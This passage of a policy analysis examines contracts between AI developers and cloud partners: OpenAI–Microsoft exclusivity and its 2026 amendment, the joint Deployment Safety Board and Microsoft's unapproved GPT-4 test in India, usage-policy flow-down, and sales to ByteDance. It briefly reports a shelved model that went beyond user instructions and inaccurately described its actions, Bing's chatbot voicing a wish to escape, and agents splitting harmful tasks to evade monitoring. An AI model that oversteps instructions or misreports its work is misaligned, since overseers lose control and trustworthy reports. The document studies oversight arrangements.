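On the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated jointly that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs. A stateless API treats each request as new, so the customer's software has to resend everything the model needs. OpenAI and Amazon were building a stateful service, which would keep an agent's memories, tool connections and permissions between requests. VentureBeat concluded that Azure suited buyers with high-volume standard tasks, such as summaries, and AWS suited buyers whose agents had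 to retain weeks of work.

Microsoft was less sure that the two deals were compatible. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50B Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). TechSpot relayed an unnamed Microsoft insider's comment that "we'll sue them if they breach it". *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026) reports that, on the record, Microsoft only quoted the joint statement about stateless APIs.

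Both sides could have found support in the published terms. Under the October summary, API products developed with third parties had to run on Azure, while other products could run on any cloud. OpenAI could argue that Frontier was a platform, so Amazon could host it. Microsoft could answer that an agent works by calling a model repeatedly, and that each call is much like the stateless requests that only Azure could host. The joint statement had also promised that OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier", would stay on Azure. That promise is compatible with Amazon's plan only if it is limited to the copies OpenAI sells itself.

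A lot of money depended on the word "stateless", which was an unreliable way to distinguish products because engineers can add memory to a service without changing the underlying model. The word had also not appeared in the October summary. A better clause would specify where the model runs and who may sell access to it, give examples of products it covers and products it doesn't, and name someone to decide quickly whether it covers new ones.

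The distinction could also have affected monitoring. If an agent's memory was stored on AWS while its model ran on Azure, Microsoft would have seen the individual requests and Amazon would have seen the plan that connected them. The two rivals would then have had to share records to detect an agent that split a harmful task into many harmless-looking steps.

Microsoft never took legal action, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, so no court has interpreted the clause.

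### What the April 2026 amendment changed

On 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft announced terms that removed the cause of the dispute (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement is short and describes an amendment, so older terms it doesn't mention may well still apply.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
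| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through APIs | On Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud; products ship first on Azure |
| Models built after AGI | Included, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Research methods and internal models | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
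| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| Computing thresholds for Microsoft's AGI work | Apply before OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves |
| Revenue that Microsoft shares with OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ended |

*Terms as the two companies summarised them.*

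According to the announcement, AGI no longer affects the revenue share, and there is no exclusivity left for it to end. The Next Web reported that the amendment removes the AGI clause entirely, but the announcement doesn't establish that. Under the October terms, AGI also ended Microsoft's access to research methods, and the companies have not said whether that rule survives. If it does, the panel still has a role until 2030. The Next Web also wrote that it had been up to Microsoft to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Fortune's account and the companies' own summary both give that role to OpenAI, so the article is not a very reliable source on this clause.

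The companies' silence about guardrails is more troubling for safety. Microsoft has a licence through 2032 to models that may be far more capable than today's. The only safety condition the companies have described publicly was to start at AGI, which now matters much less to the contract. They may have kept that condition, replaced it with a better one or dropped it.

### After exclusivity

As OpenAI's models spread to Amazon's and Google's clouds, customers got a choice of cloud, but OpenAI now has to check more partners' safeguards.

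Microsoft lost a selling point and its shares fell about 3 per cent on the day, but its financial interest in OpenAI remains large. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts Microsoft's income from the OpenAI agreements at about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11 per cent of the company's revenue. The February statement said that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If that still holds, Microsoft earns money when Amazon sells an OpenAI model, at least until the payments reach their cap.

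The new payment terms may weaken OpenAI's incentive to check safeguards on Azure. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's models. Unless an undisclosed fee has replaced that share, OpenAI now earns more from a customer who buys directly than from one who buys from Microsoft. OpenAI still has its reputation to protect on Azure, but a developer is likely to spend more on checking safeguards where it also gets paid. A contract can correct for this by making the partner pay for the checks.

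Foley quotes two analysts at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft who disagreed about which company had the advantage. Wes Miller thought the change would ease regulators' worries about lock-in, and that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry thought Microsoft could now offer the best models from any developer, while OpenAI had to be the best to attract cloud companies. Ending exclusivity gives OpenAI more freedom to leave a careless partner, but if Berry is right, it also puts more pressure on OpenAI to release strong models early.

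### Anthropic's terms with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic never had to make concessions to get out of an arrangement like OpenAI's. In April 2026 it called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", and said in the same announcement that Claude was available on all three of the largest clouds. "Primary" here means that Anthropic does most of its work on AWS, and it gives Amazon no evident right to keep Claude off rival clouds.

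Anthropic's prospectus describes "direct contractual relationships with our customers", with a fee to each cloud company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Anthropic pays such fees on nearly half of its sales. Microsoft, by contrast, used to pay OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

The prospectus's description fits the services Anthropic runs itself better than it fits Bedrock, where customers contract with AWS. The difference matters for safety because a developer that contracts directly with customers can enforce its own usage rules without asking the partner to act.

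Anthropic could not easily leave a cloud partner that supplies so much of its computing, and it has committed to minimum spending with Google and Microsoft until 2033 and with Amazon until 2036. The partners have less formal power over Anthropic than this dependence gives them in practice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Google's stake, which is mostly non-voting, is capped at 14.99 per cent, like Amazon's.

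No public document shows the rest of the licence's terms, including whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft has a right to Anthropic's future models, may see its research methods or may train on Claude's answers. The partners' filings are little help. Cape Fear Advisors found that Microsoft did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, referred only to "a private company".

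### One model and one agent under three sets of terms

Suppose OpenAI finishes a new GPT model and a new agent. It sells the model through a stateless API. The agent handles insurance claims over several weeks and retains information from each file. The insurer from the earlier example keeps its data on AWS and wants to buy both products there.

| Terms | The new model | The claims agent | Undisclosed |
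|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft could sell it, on Azure only | OpenAI could sell it, running on Azure; Microsoft could probably build the same technology into its own agent | The contract's wording on products |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft could sell it; on Azure only, except to US national security customers | Any cloud could serve it if it was not an API product; only Azure could if it was one developed with a third party | What counts as an API product |
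| April 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft and any cloud company that OpenAI chooses may sell it, with Azure first | The same | How long Azure's head start lasts |

*The 2023 row relies on press reports and on the permissions that the companies described as new in October 2025.*

Under the 2023 terms, the insurer would have had to send its claims to Azure, whichever company it paid. In October 2025, the model was still unavailable on AWS, and whether Amazon could offer the agent depended on the definition that Microsoft and OpenAI later argued about. Since April 2026, the insurer can buy both on AWS once OpenAI and Amazon offer them there. The wait might be an hour or several months.

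Under the published wording, Azure loses its head start on a product if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, both conditions have to hold, so OpenAI would have to wait if Microsoft could support the agent but chose not to. Foley and The Next Web both read the "and" as "or", which is more natural and would let OpenAI launch elsewhere. On that reading, if Microsoft declined to launch the claims agent because its staff thought it unsafe, OpenAI might be free to launch it on AWS the same day. The companies have not said whether a refusal on safety grounds counts.

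## Approving a release together

When a cloud partner runs a developer's model on its own servers, either company could release that model to the public, so the two need to agree on who may release a new model and what evidence is required. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board for this purpose. The best-documented test of the board is a release that Microsoft made without its approval.

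### How the Deployment Safety Board works

The main public account of the board is two paragraphs in a paper that Microsoft (2023) wrote for the UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required a review.

A review begins when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability the companies have agreed on in advance. The review must happen before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means building the model into another product, such as a search engine. Staff prepare files for the board on how they identified, measured and reduced the risks. The evidence can include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then does its own review of the finished product with its filters and other safeguards in place.

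The trigger is a little circular, because a model needs a review only if it is capable enough, but finding out what it can do is part of the review. Someone therefore has to test the model beforehand, and that may be the company that wants to release it. A contract can avoid this by requiring a review of every model that is above a certain size or replaces the developer's best one.

Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but left out much of what an outsider would need to judge how strict those reviews were.

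| Feature | In Microsoft's paper | Not in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability thresholds agreed by both companies | The thresholds, and who measures a model against them |
| Scope | First release and downstream deployment | Whether a small test on the public counts |
| Evidence | Files on how staff handled the risks | The files themselves, and any minimum set of tests |
| Membership | Nothing | Who sits on the board, and how many from each company |
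| Votes | Nothing | Whether approval has to be unanimous, and what happens in a tie |
| Power to block | Nothing | Whether either company may release a model that the board has rejected |

*Microsoft's account of the board, October 2023.*

OpenAI has published more about its internal decisions. In December 2023 it announced an advisory group that would review safety reports and send them to executives and directors. Executives would decide whether to release a model, and the directors could reverse their decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). OpenAI later gave a safety committee of its directors the power to delay a launch. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* names its chair, Zico Kolter, and three other members. Outsiders therefore know who can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but not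 who, if anyone, can stop Microsoft from releasing it.

It is also unclear whether the joint board still meets. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention it when they summarised their new terms in October 2025 and April 2026. Even if it still meets, a board made up of Microsoft and OpenAI has no obvious authority over Amazon, which now serves OpenAI's models too. Anyone judging the current arrangement would want to know when the board last reviewed a model and which model it was.

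### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, well before GPT-4 existed. It told Semafor that the tests began in India in late 2020 and used "earlier models". Microsoft says that OpenAI shared its next GPT model with the company in the summer of 2022, and that Microsoft began working out how to use it in Bing.

That November, members of the public in India were talking to a Bing chatbot called Sydney. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes problems much like those that became famous a few months later. On 23 November, one user complained on Microsoft's support site about the chatbot's "rude" replies, according to Digital Trends, which also mentions tests in Indonesia. When journalists found the complaint in February 2023, Microsoft told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier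 models.

The question of approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the India test to the New York Times in a report republished by the NZ Herald. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

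Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations, since Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint.

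In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in the New Yorker, in an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that they found OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the joint board. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam says it did so after the New Yorker's article, but this is a second-hand account, and Microsoft may have corrected itself earlier.

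A month later, Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury in Musk v. Altman about the test. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Together, her testimony and Microsoft's confirmation make the central facts fairly well established.

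| Date | What Microsoft said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tests in India began in late 2020, on "earlier models" | Semafor |
| February 2023 | Sydney was an old code name, and its tests began more than a year before | Futurism |
| June 2024 | The India tests used no OpenAI model | NZ Herald |
| By 2026 | Microsoft did test GPT-4 on Bing in India | Madhyamam |

*Microsoft's public accounts of the India test.*

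The 2023 statements may have been literally true. A test that began with older models in 2020 could have switched to GPT-4 two years later, a change Microsoft did not mention. The 2024 denial, however, contradicts the later confirmation. Shaw may have passed on what colleagues told him, so the contradiction does not prove that he meant to mislead anyone, but it shows that an outsider could not rely on the company's word about which model it had released.

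His reference to a predecessor is also puzzling, because Microsoft's 2023 paper dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Perhaps the companies reorganised the board in between. If so, Microsoft has not explained which body should have reviewed the India test.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's directors, who are separate from the Deployment Safety Board, were supposed to oversee the whole company. According to Madhyamam, one of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of the India test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central also reports that Altman was present and did not share the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

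Madhyamam also writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it. Some OpenAI staff may have known of a proposal, objected, and found out only later that Microsoft had gone ahead. The published accounts don't establish when Altman himself found out, which matters because he can't be blamed for keeping quiet about something he did not know.

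Fortune (2026) reported that the jury also heard from McCauley, in a recorded deposition, and from Helen Toner, another former director. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. This account supports the general claim that directors lacked reliable information, but it does not mention India and adds no details about the test.

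Other witnesses described similar gaps that did not involve Microsoft. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Futurism, which reported this, calls the safety board internal, so it may not have been the joint one. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

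These cases suggest that even a careful developer needs safeguards within its own company as well as against a careless partner. If Murati is right, a developer's staff could bypass a review because someone senior told them it was unnecessary. A contract should require the reviewers to sign a written exemption before anyone skips a review, so that nobody has to take an executive's word for it.

### Why a low-risk release still mattered

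The India test may well have done little harm. The complaints were that the chatbot was rude and unreliable, not that it had helped anyone commit a serious crime, and OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 anyway. A limited test also exposes fewer people to a fault than a worldwide launch does, and some faults appear only when ordinary people use a product. As Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of testing "in the wild", which it contrasts with the more cautious approach of keeping products in the lab until they are safe.

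But the argument relies on hindsight. In November 2022 the joint board had not yet assessed GPT-4, so Microsoft could not cite its findings as evidence that the model was safe. The users in India also didn't know they were trying an unreleased model, so they couldn't decide whether to take part.

Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer told the jury that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was judging assumed facts about a different model. His reasoning still applies to India, because it depends on the purpose of reviewers and directors, not on how dangerous the model was.

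The precedent was the more serious problem. Microsoft skipped the review and, a few months later, launched the product to a much larger audience. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Staff who watched this would reasonably conclude that the review was optional, and would remember that when a more dangerous model came along.

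The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argues that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, OpenAI's own caution may not matter much, because Microsoft's decisions determine whether an unsafe model reaches the public. The post expresses uncertainty about how much access Microsoft had. Its argument holds only if Microsoft can deploy a model without OpenAI's consent, as it apparently could in India.

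### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) connected his conversation to the earlier complaints from India. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

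Microsoft launched Bing Chat even though OpenAI had reportedly warned it about building an early version of the model into Bing, and specifically about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* credits the report of the warning to the Wall Street Journal.

The companies were also competing for attention. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, as relayed by Business Standard, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before opening ChatGPT to the public. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT. A partner in Microsoft's position has reason to hurry and to suspect that a rival's safety warning is partly commercially motivated.

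Microsoft's 2023 paper described extensive testing of the model with OpenAI, followed by many rounds of testing on the chatbot itself before the preview. It also listed filters, a gradual release and limits on the length of conversations. But Microsoft restricted conversations to five turns only after the public had found that long ones went wrong, even though users in India had reported similar behaviour more than two months before the launch.

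If Shaw's account is right, the February failure differs from the one in India because the companies did review GPT-4 before this launch, and they approved a product already known to be misbehaving. Nobody has published what the reviewers looked at, so outsiders cannot tell whether they saw the Indian complaints and thought them minor, or never saw them. A contract can prevent the second possibility by requiring the partner to give reviewers every complaint and incident from earlier tests.

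They may also have approved something different from what Microsoft launched. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* notes that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human feedback, which makes a model more polite and more willing to refuse, but that Bing used another version. Tests of one version are weak evidence of how the other behaves in a long conversation. An approval should identify the exact version of the model, the instructions and filters around it, and the product it goes into. A partner that substantially changes any of these should have to return to the reviewers.

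### Writing a review clause that works

The India test exposes a basic weakness of joint review. Microsoft had access to the model and ran the search engine, so it could start the test regardless of the board's view. The board may have had a formal right to object, but no public account suggests that it could shut down a deployment. Reviewers need the right to forbid a release, and the contract has to penalize a partner that ignores them. For example, it could require the partner to suspend the product at once and lose early access to the developer's next model.

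The clause must also cover what happens if the reviewers can't agree or don't answer. If silence counts as approval, a partner can release a model simply because the board was slow, but if it counts as refusal, a developer can delay a competitor's product by not answering. A reasonable rule is to require explicit approval for every release, but also require the reviewers to answer within a fixed number of days and explain any refusal in writing.

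The contract should also define "test". Companies routinely call an early release a test, a preview or an experiment, and staff may honestly believe that the deployment rules don't apply yet. If a partner tries a new model on 1 per cent of its search users in one country, that may be hundreds of thousands of people who haven't agreed to take part. The contract should count any use by people outside the two companies as a deployment, unless they are testers who know what they are testing and have agreed to it. Small trials with a user limit and an end date could still have a faster review.

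Finally, the contract should specify who hears about a breach. McCauley apparently learned of the India test by chance. If the notice goes only to the other company's chief executive, they may not pass it on, because they have a commercial relationship to protect. It is safer to send it to a named committee of directors at each company within a few days, with the model's version, the number of people who used it and any complaints so far. Limiting the notice to safety matters also reduces the risk that two competitors exchange launch plans.

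### Separate decisions under separate frameworks

Companies can review a release without a joint board. Each can decide under its own safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. This is simpler and avoids deadlock, since each company controls only its own service. With three clouds selling the same model, it may also be the only practical arrangement.

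The main difficulty is that partners' frameworks may not fully cover models that other companies build. In a 2023 paper, for example, Microsoft promised to arrange testing by independent experts before releasing highly capable models "that may be trained by Microsoft". For OpenAI's models, it told readers to consult OpenAI's answers to the UK government alongside its own. Microsoft's internal red team, specialists who attack AI products to find faults, was to examine every high-risk product, whoever had trained the model. Another developer's model in a high-risk product would therefore get Microsoft's product review, but the promise of independent testing did not cover it.

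In early 2025, Amazon and Google both published safety frameworks written mainly for the frontier models they develop themselves. Neither framework describes what the company does before adding a new Claude or GPT model to its catalogue. A developer that wants its partner to carry out an independent review should therefore put the required tests in the contract rather than rely on the partner's framework.

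A partner can still add protection without the developer's help. When Microsoft began hosting Meta's Llama 2, it turned on its own content filter by default, partly to catch mistakes by the model. But a filter can't replace the partner's decision about whether to serve a model in the first place.

When the developer and its partners decide separately, the effect of a refusal also depends on who refuses. If the developer holds a model back, it should stay off every cloud, as long as the contracts forbid partners from releasing it first. If one partner refuses, customers can buy the model elsewhere, so the refusal protects that partner's reputation more than the public. A partner's refusal is much more useful if the partner has to share its reasons with the developer, and the developer has to pass any serious safety finding on to the other clouds. Otherwise Google could find a dangerous flaw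 in a model while Amazon kept selling it.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). If Microsoft still has its rights to OpenAI's internal models, those rights might cover the shelved model. The developer's refusal therefore has to bind its partners. Contracts should make any model the developer withdraws on safety grounds off limits to every partner, including for trials and for training other models, until the developer clears it in writing.

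## Deciding who may use the model and for what

Once a model is ready for release, the developer and its cloud partner have to agree on who may buy it and what customers may do with it. Developers publish usage policies that forbid uses such as building weapons or running scams, and some also refuse customers from certain countries. Customers who buy directly from the developer accept these rules when they sign up, but those who buy through the cloud partner often have a contract with the partner, which may not include the developer's rules.

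### Passing on the developer's rules or applying the partner's own

A developer can use a flow-down clause to require its partner to impose the developer's rules on every customer. Some of the clearest published examples come from Azure's catalogue of other companies' models. Microsoft's *model specific terms* requires customers of xAI's Grok model to follow xAI's acceptable use policy. It also names xAI as a third-party beneficiary, meaning a company that can enforce a contract it didn't sign. xAI can therefore act directly against an Azure customer who misuses Grok, even if Microsoft would rather keep the customer.

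Meta has the same right over customers who buy certain Llama models from Azure. Its terms also withdraw permission from any customer whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the previous month. That limit stops Meta's largest competitors from using Llama on these terms, and it has little to do with safety. Flow-down clauses can protect a developer's business as well as the public, so a partner should read each condition before agreeing to pass it on.

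In the other approach, the partner writes its own rules and applies them to every model it sells. Microsoft, for example, has a code of conduct for all customers of its AI services, in addition to its general Acceptable Use Policy. Customers prefer this because they have one set of rules to learn, however many models they use. The partner also doesn't have to change its contracts whenever one of a dozen developers revises a policy.

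Developers have good reasons to want their cloud partners to pass on their rules to customers. Developers know the most about what their models can do, and without this, a customer they have turned away can buy the same model from a partner. But a partner that accepts a flow-down clause gives a competitor some say over its customers. If the developer can change its policy at any time, it could even forbid a use that is profitable for the partner.

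A workable compromise is to let the partner keep its own usage policy but set a minimum standard in the contract, listing the uses and customers the partner must always refuse. The developer can add to the list with, say, 60 days' notice. If the danger is urgent, the notice could be a few hours, provided the developer applies the same restriction to the customers it serves directly.

The list of restrictions has to cover customers as well as uses. Two companies may forbid the same uses, such as malware and fraud, and still disagree about whether to sell to a law-abiding company in Beijing.

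### Whose rules apply on each cloud

Microsoft's own code governs OpenAI's models on Azure. An earlier version, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, was stricter about who could buy. Customers had to register, and Microsoft sold only to enterprises and partners it had approved. The old code also required meaningful human oversight where appropriate, so an insurer that let a model reject claims might have needed an employee to check the rejections. Microsoft has since replaced its separate codes with a single one, partly to fit new laws such as the EU's AI Act.

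*AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the software vendor Optro, lists the policies that apply to the vendor's AI features. It lists Microsoft's code of conduct and Acceptable Use Policy for Azure OpenAI, and OpenAI's usage policy for a product that uses OpenAI directly. For Claude, it links to Microsoft's documentation for the service terms but to Anthropic's policy for the rules on use. One vendor's list is weak evidence about everyone's contracts, but it is consistent with how the services work, since Microsoft runs the GPT models on Azure and Anthropic runs Claude there.

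| Service | Whose rules on use bind the customer | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT on Azure | Microsoft's | Microsoft publishes the code |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic's | Likely; Anthropic runs and sells the service |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic's, alongside AWS's terms | The customer accepts both at sign-up |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS's, plus any that AWS passes on | Depends on the licence attached to the model |
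| Claude on Google Cloud, run by Google | Google's, plus any that Google passes on | Depends on the licence attached to the model |
| Claude on Google Cloud, run by Anthropic | Anthropic's | Likely, by analogy with AWS |

Amazon and Google have attached Anthropic's licence terms to Claude in their catalogues in the past, so they probably pass on at least some of Anthropic's rules. To check, a buyer can open the licence for the particular model and look for a link to Anthropic's usage policy, and for wording on whether the current version applies or the one in force on the day of purchase.

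OpenAI's newer arrangements with Amazon and Google are harder to judge because the companies have not published their terms on customers. Those terms may be stricter than the ones in OpenAI's first license to Microsoft, since OpenAI had far more bargaining power in 2026.

### Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Chinese companies

OpenAI restricts access to its API by country. Its *Supported countries and territories* leaves out China and warns that "accessing or offering access" anywhere not on the list can lead to a blocked or suspended account. That threatens a small reseller that buys from OpenAI and resells to customers in Shanghai, but not Microsoft, which runs the models itself under its own licence and doesn't need an OpenAI account.

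In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, by Ford and Hawkins, described how much business Microsoft had built on this difference. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, mostly for OpenAI's models, and was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant buyers. All four companies train their own AI models.

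According to the same report, Microsoft sets its own policy on selling GPT models in China because of its unusual partnership with OpenAI. It also sells other developers' models there, but not Anthropic's. In July 2025, Microsoft's then chief commercial officer, Judson Althoff, told sales staff that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. It had roughly tripled in a year, after rising 400 per cent the year before, which amounts to about a fifteenfold increase in two years from a base Microsoft has not disclosed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress that the whole China business made up only about 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024.

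On 18 November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported, citing two unnamed people, that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Azure, primarily for OpenAI's models. The same day, the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, said in the press release *Moolenaar* (2026) that it was unacceptable for a company with "crucial contracts with the Pentagon" to supply ByteDance with advanced technology. The committee cited the news report as the reason for its request, so the request doesn't independently confirm the deal.

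The deal was still unfinished the next day and ByteDance had not responded, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (2026). Jiemian also reported that Microsoft believes ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks such as software development. Jiemian estimated ByteDance's existing spending at nearly $1 billion a year, slightly below Bloomberg's estimate. Neither outlet said how many years the extra $500 million would cover, so it is unclear how much faster ByteDance's spending would grow.

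#### Microsoft's case and OpenAI's

Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so each company's case has to be inferred from its policies and from what unnamed people told reporters.

Microsoft has a licence to sell OpenAI's models, and no report suggests that the sales broke the law. In China it sells AI models only to established companies, but to comply with local regulations rather than to prevent misuse. It uses automated monitoring to stop customers from building competing products. Under its agreements with OpenAI, it also keeps OpenAI's models off servers in China for fear that someone would steal the technology. Chinese customers connect to data centres in places such as Singapore, and much of their spending supports their expansion outside China.

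OpenAI and Microsoft evidently foresaw that Chinese companies might use the models, since they agreed on where the servers holding the weights could be. If OpenAI had also negotiated a right to refuse individual customers, it would presumably have used it instead of complaining. More likely, it used the contract to protect its technology from theft and left the choice of customers to Microsoft.

OpenAI doesn't sell in China because it fears theft of its intellectual property and harmful uses. This restriction achieves little if companies there can buy the same models from Microsoft. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI has complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese firms are distilling its models. Bloomberg had reported similar private complaints in June but could not establish what changes, if any, OpenAI had requested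 from Microsoft.

Money probably makes the disagreement worse. Microsoft no longer shares its resale revenue with OpenAI, so it apparently keeps the income while OpenAI runs the risk that ByteDance will copy OpenAI's models. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to object as well as a safety one. Microsoft also decides how much risk to accept, even though OpenAI would bear most of the loss.

Microsoft's weakest point is its monitoring. Ford and Hawkins found that it monitors customers in China no more closely than any others. Microsoft knows that its largest AI customer builds rival models, and it could watch every such customer more closely, wherever the customer is based. That would avoid treating customers differently because of their nationality, which Microsoft may think unfair, and it would cover American companies, which can distil models too.

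| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not offer its API in China | Confirmed | OpenAI's published list |
| A House committee has asked Microsoft for a briefing | Confirmed | Select Committee on the CCP |
| ByteDance spends about $1 billion a year with Microsoft | Reported | Unnamed people, in Ford and Hawkins; an estimate in Jiemian |
| Microsoft keeps OpenAI's models off servers in China | Reported | Unnamed people, in Ford and Hawkins |
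| ByteDance may spend another $500 million or so | Reported; unfinished on 19 November | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
| OpenAI has complained to Microsoft about distillation | Reported twice | Unnamed people, in both accounts |
| ByteDance has distilled OpenAI's models | Not alleged in either account | None |

### Distillation through a cloud

The suspicion in the ByteDance case comes largely from American developers' allegations against other Chinese companies. Semafor reported in *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek had distilled its models without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also accused Alibaba's Qwen team of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through nearly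 25,000 accounts. Stan points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) that ByteDance is the only major Chinese lab Anthropic has not accused.

ByteDance may have stricter rules on distillation than its competitors. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distil rival models in 2023, well before the United States threatened sanctions over distillation. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports intense debate about the policy inside the company, whose best models have fallen behind those of smaller rivals. Outsiders can't easily verify an internal ban, and a company that is falling behind has a growing incentive to relax it. Still, on the public evidence, ByteDance is less likely to be distilling rival models than several companies that don't have a large Azure contract.

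The accusations are disputed. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In July 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

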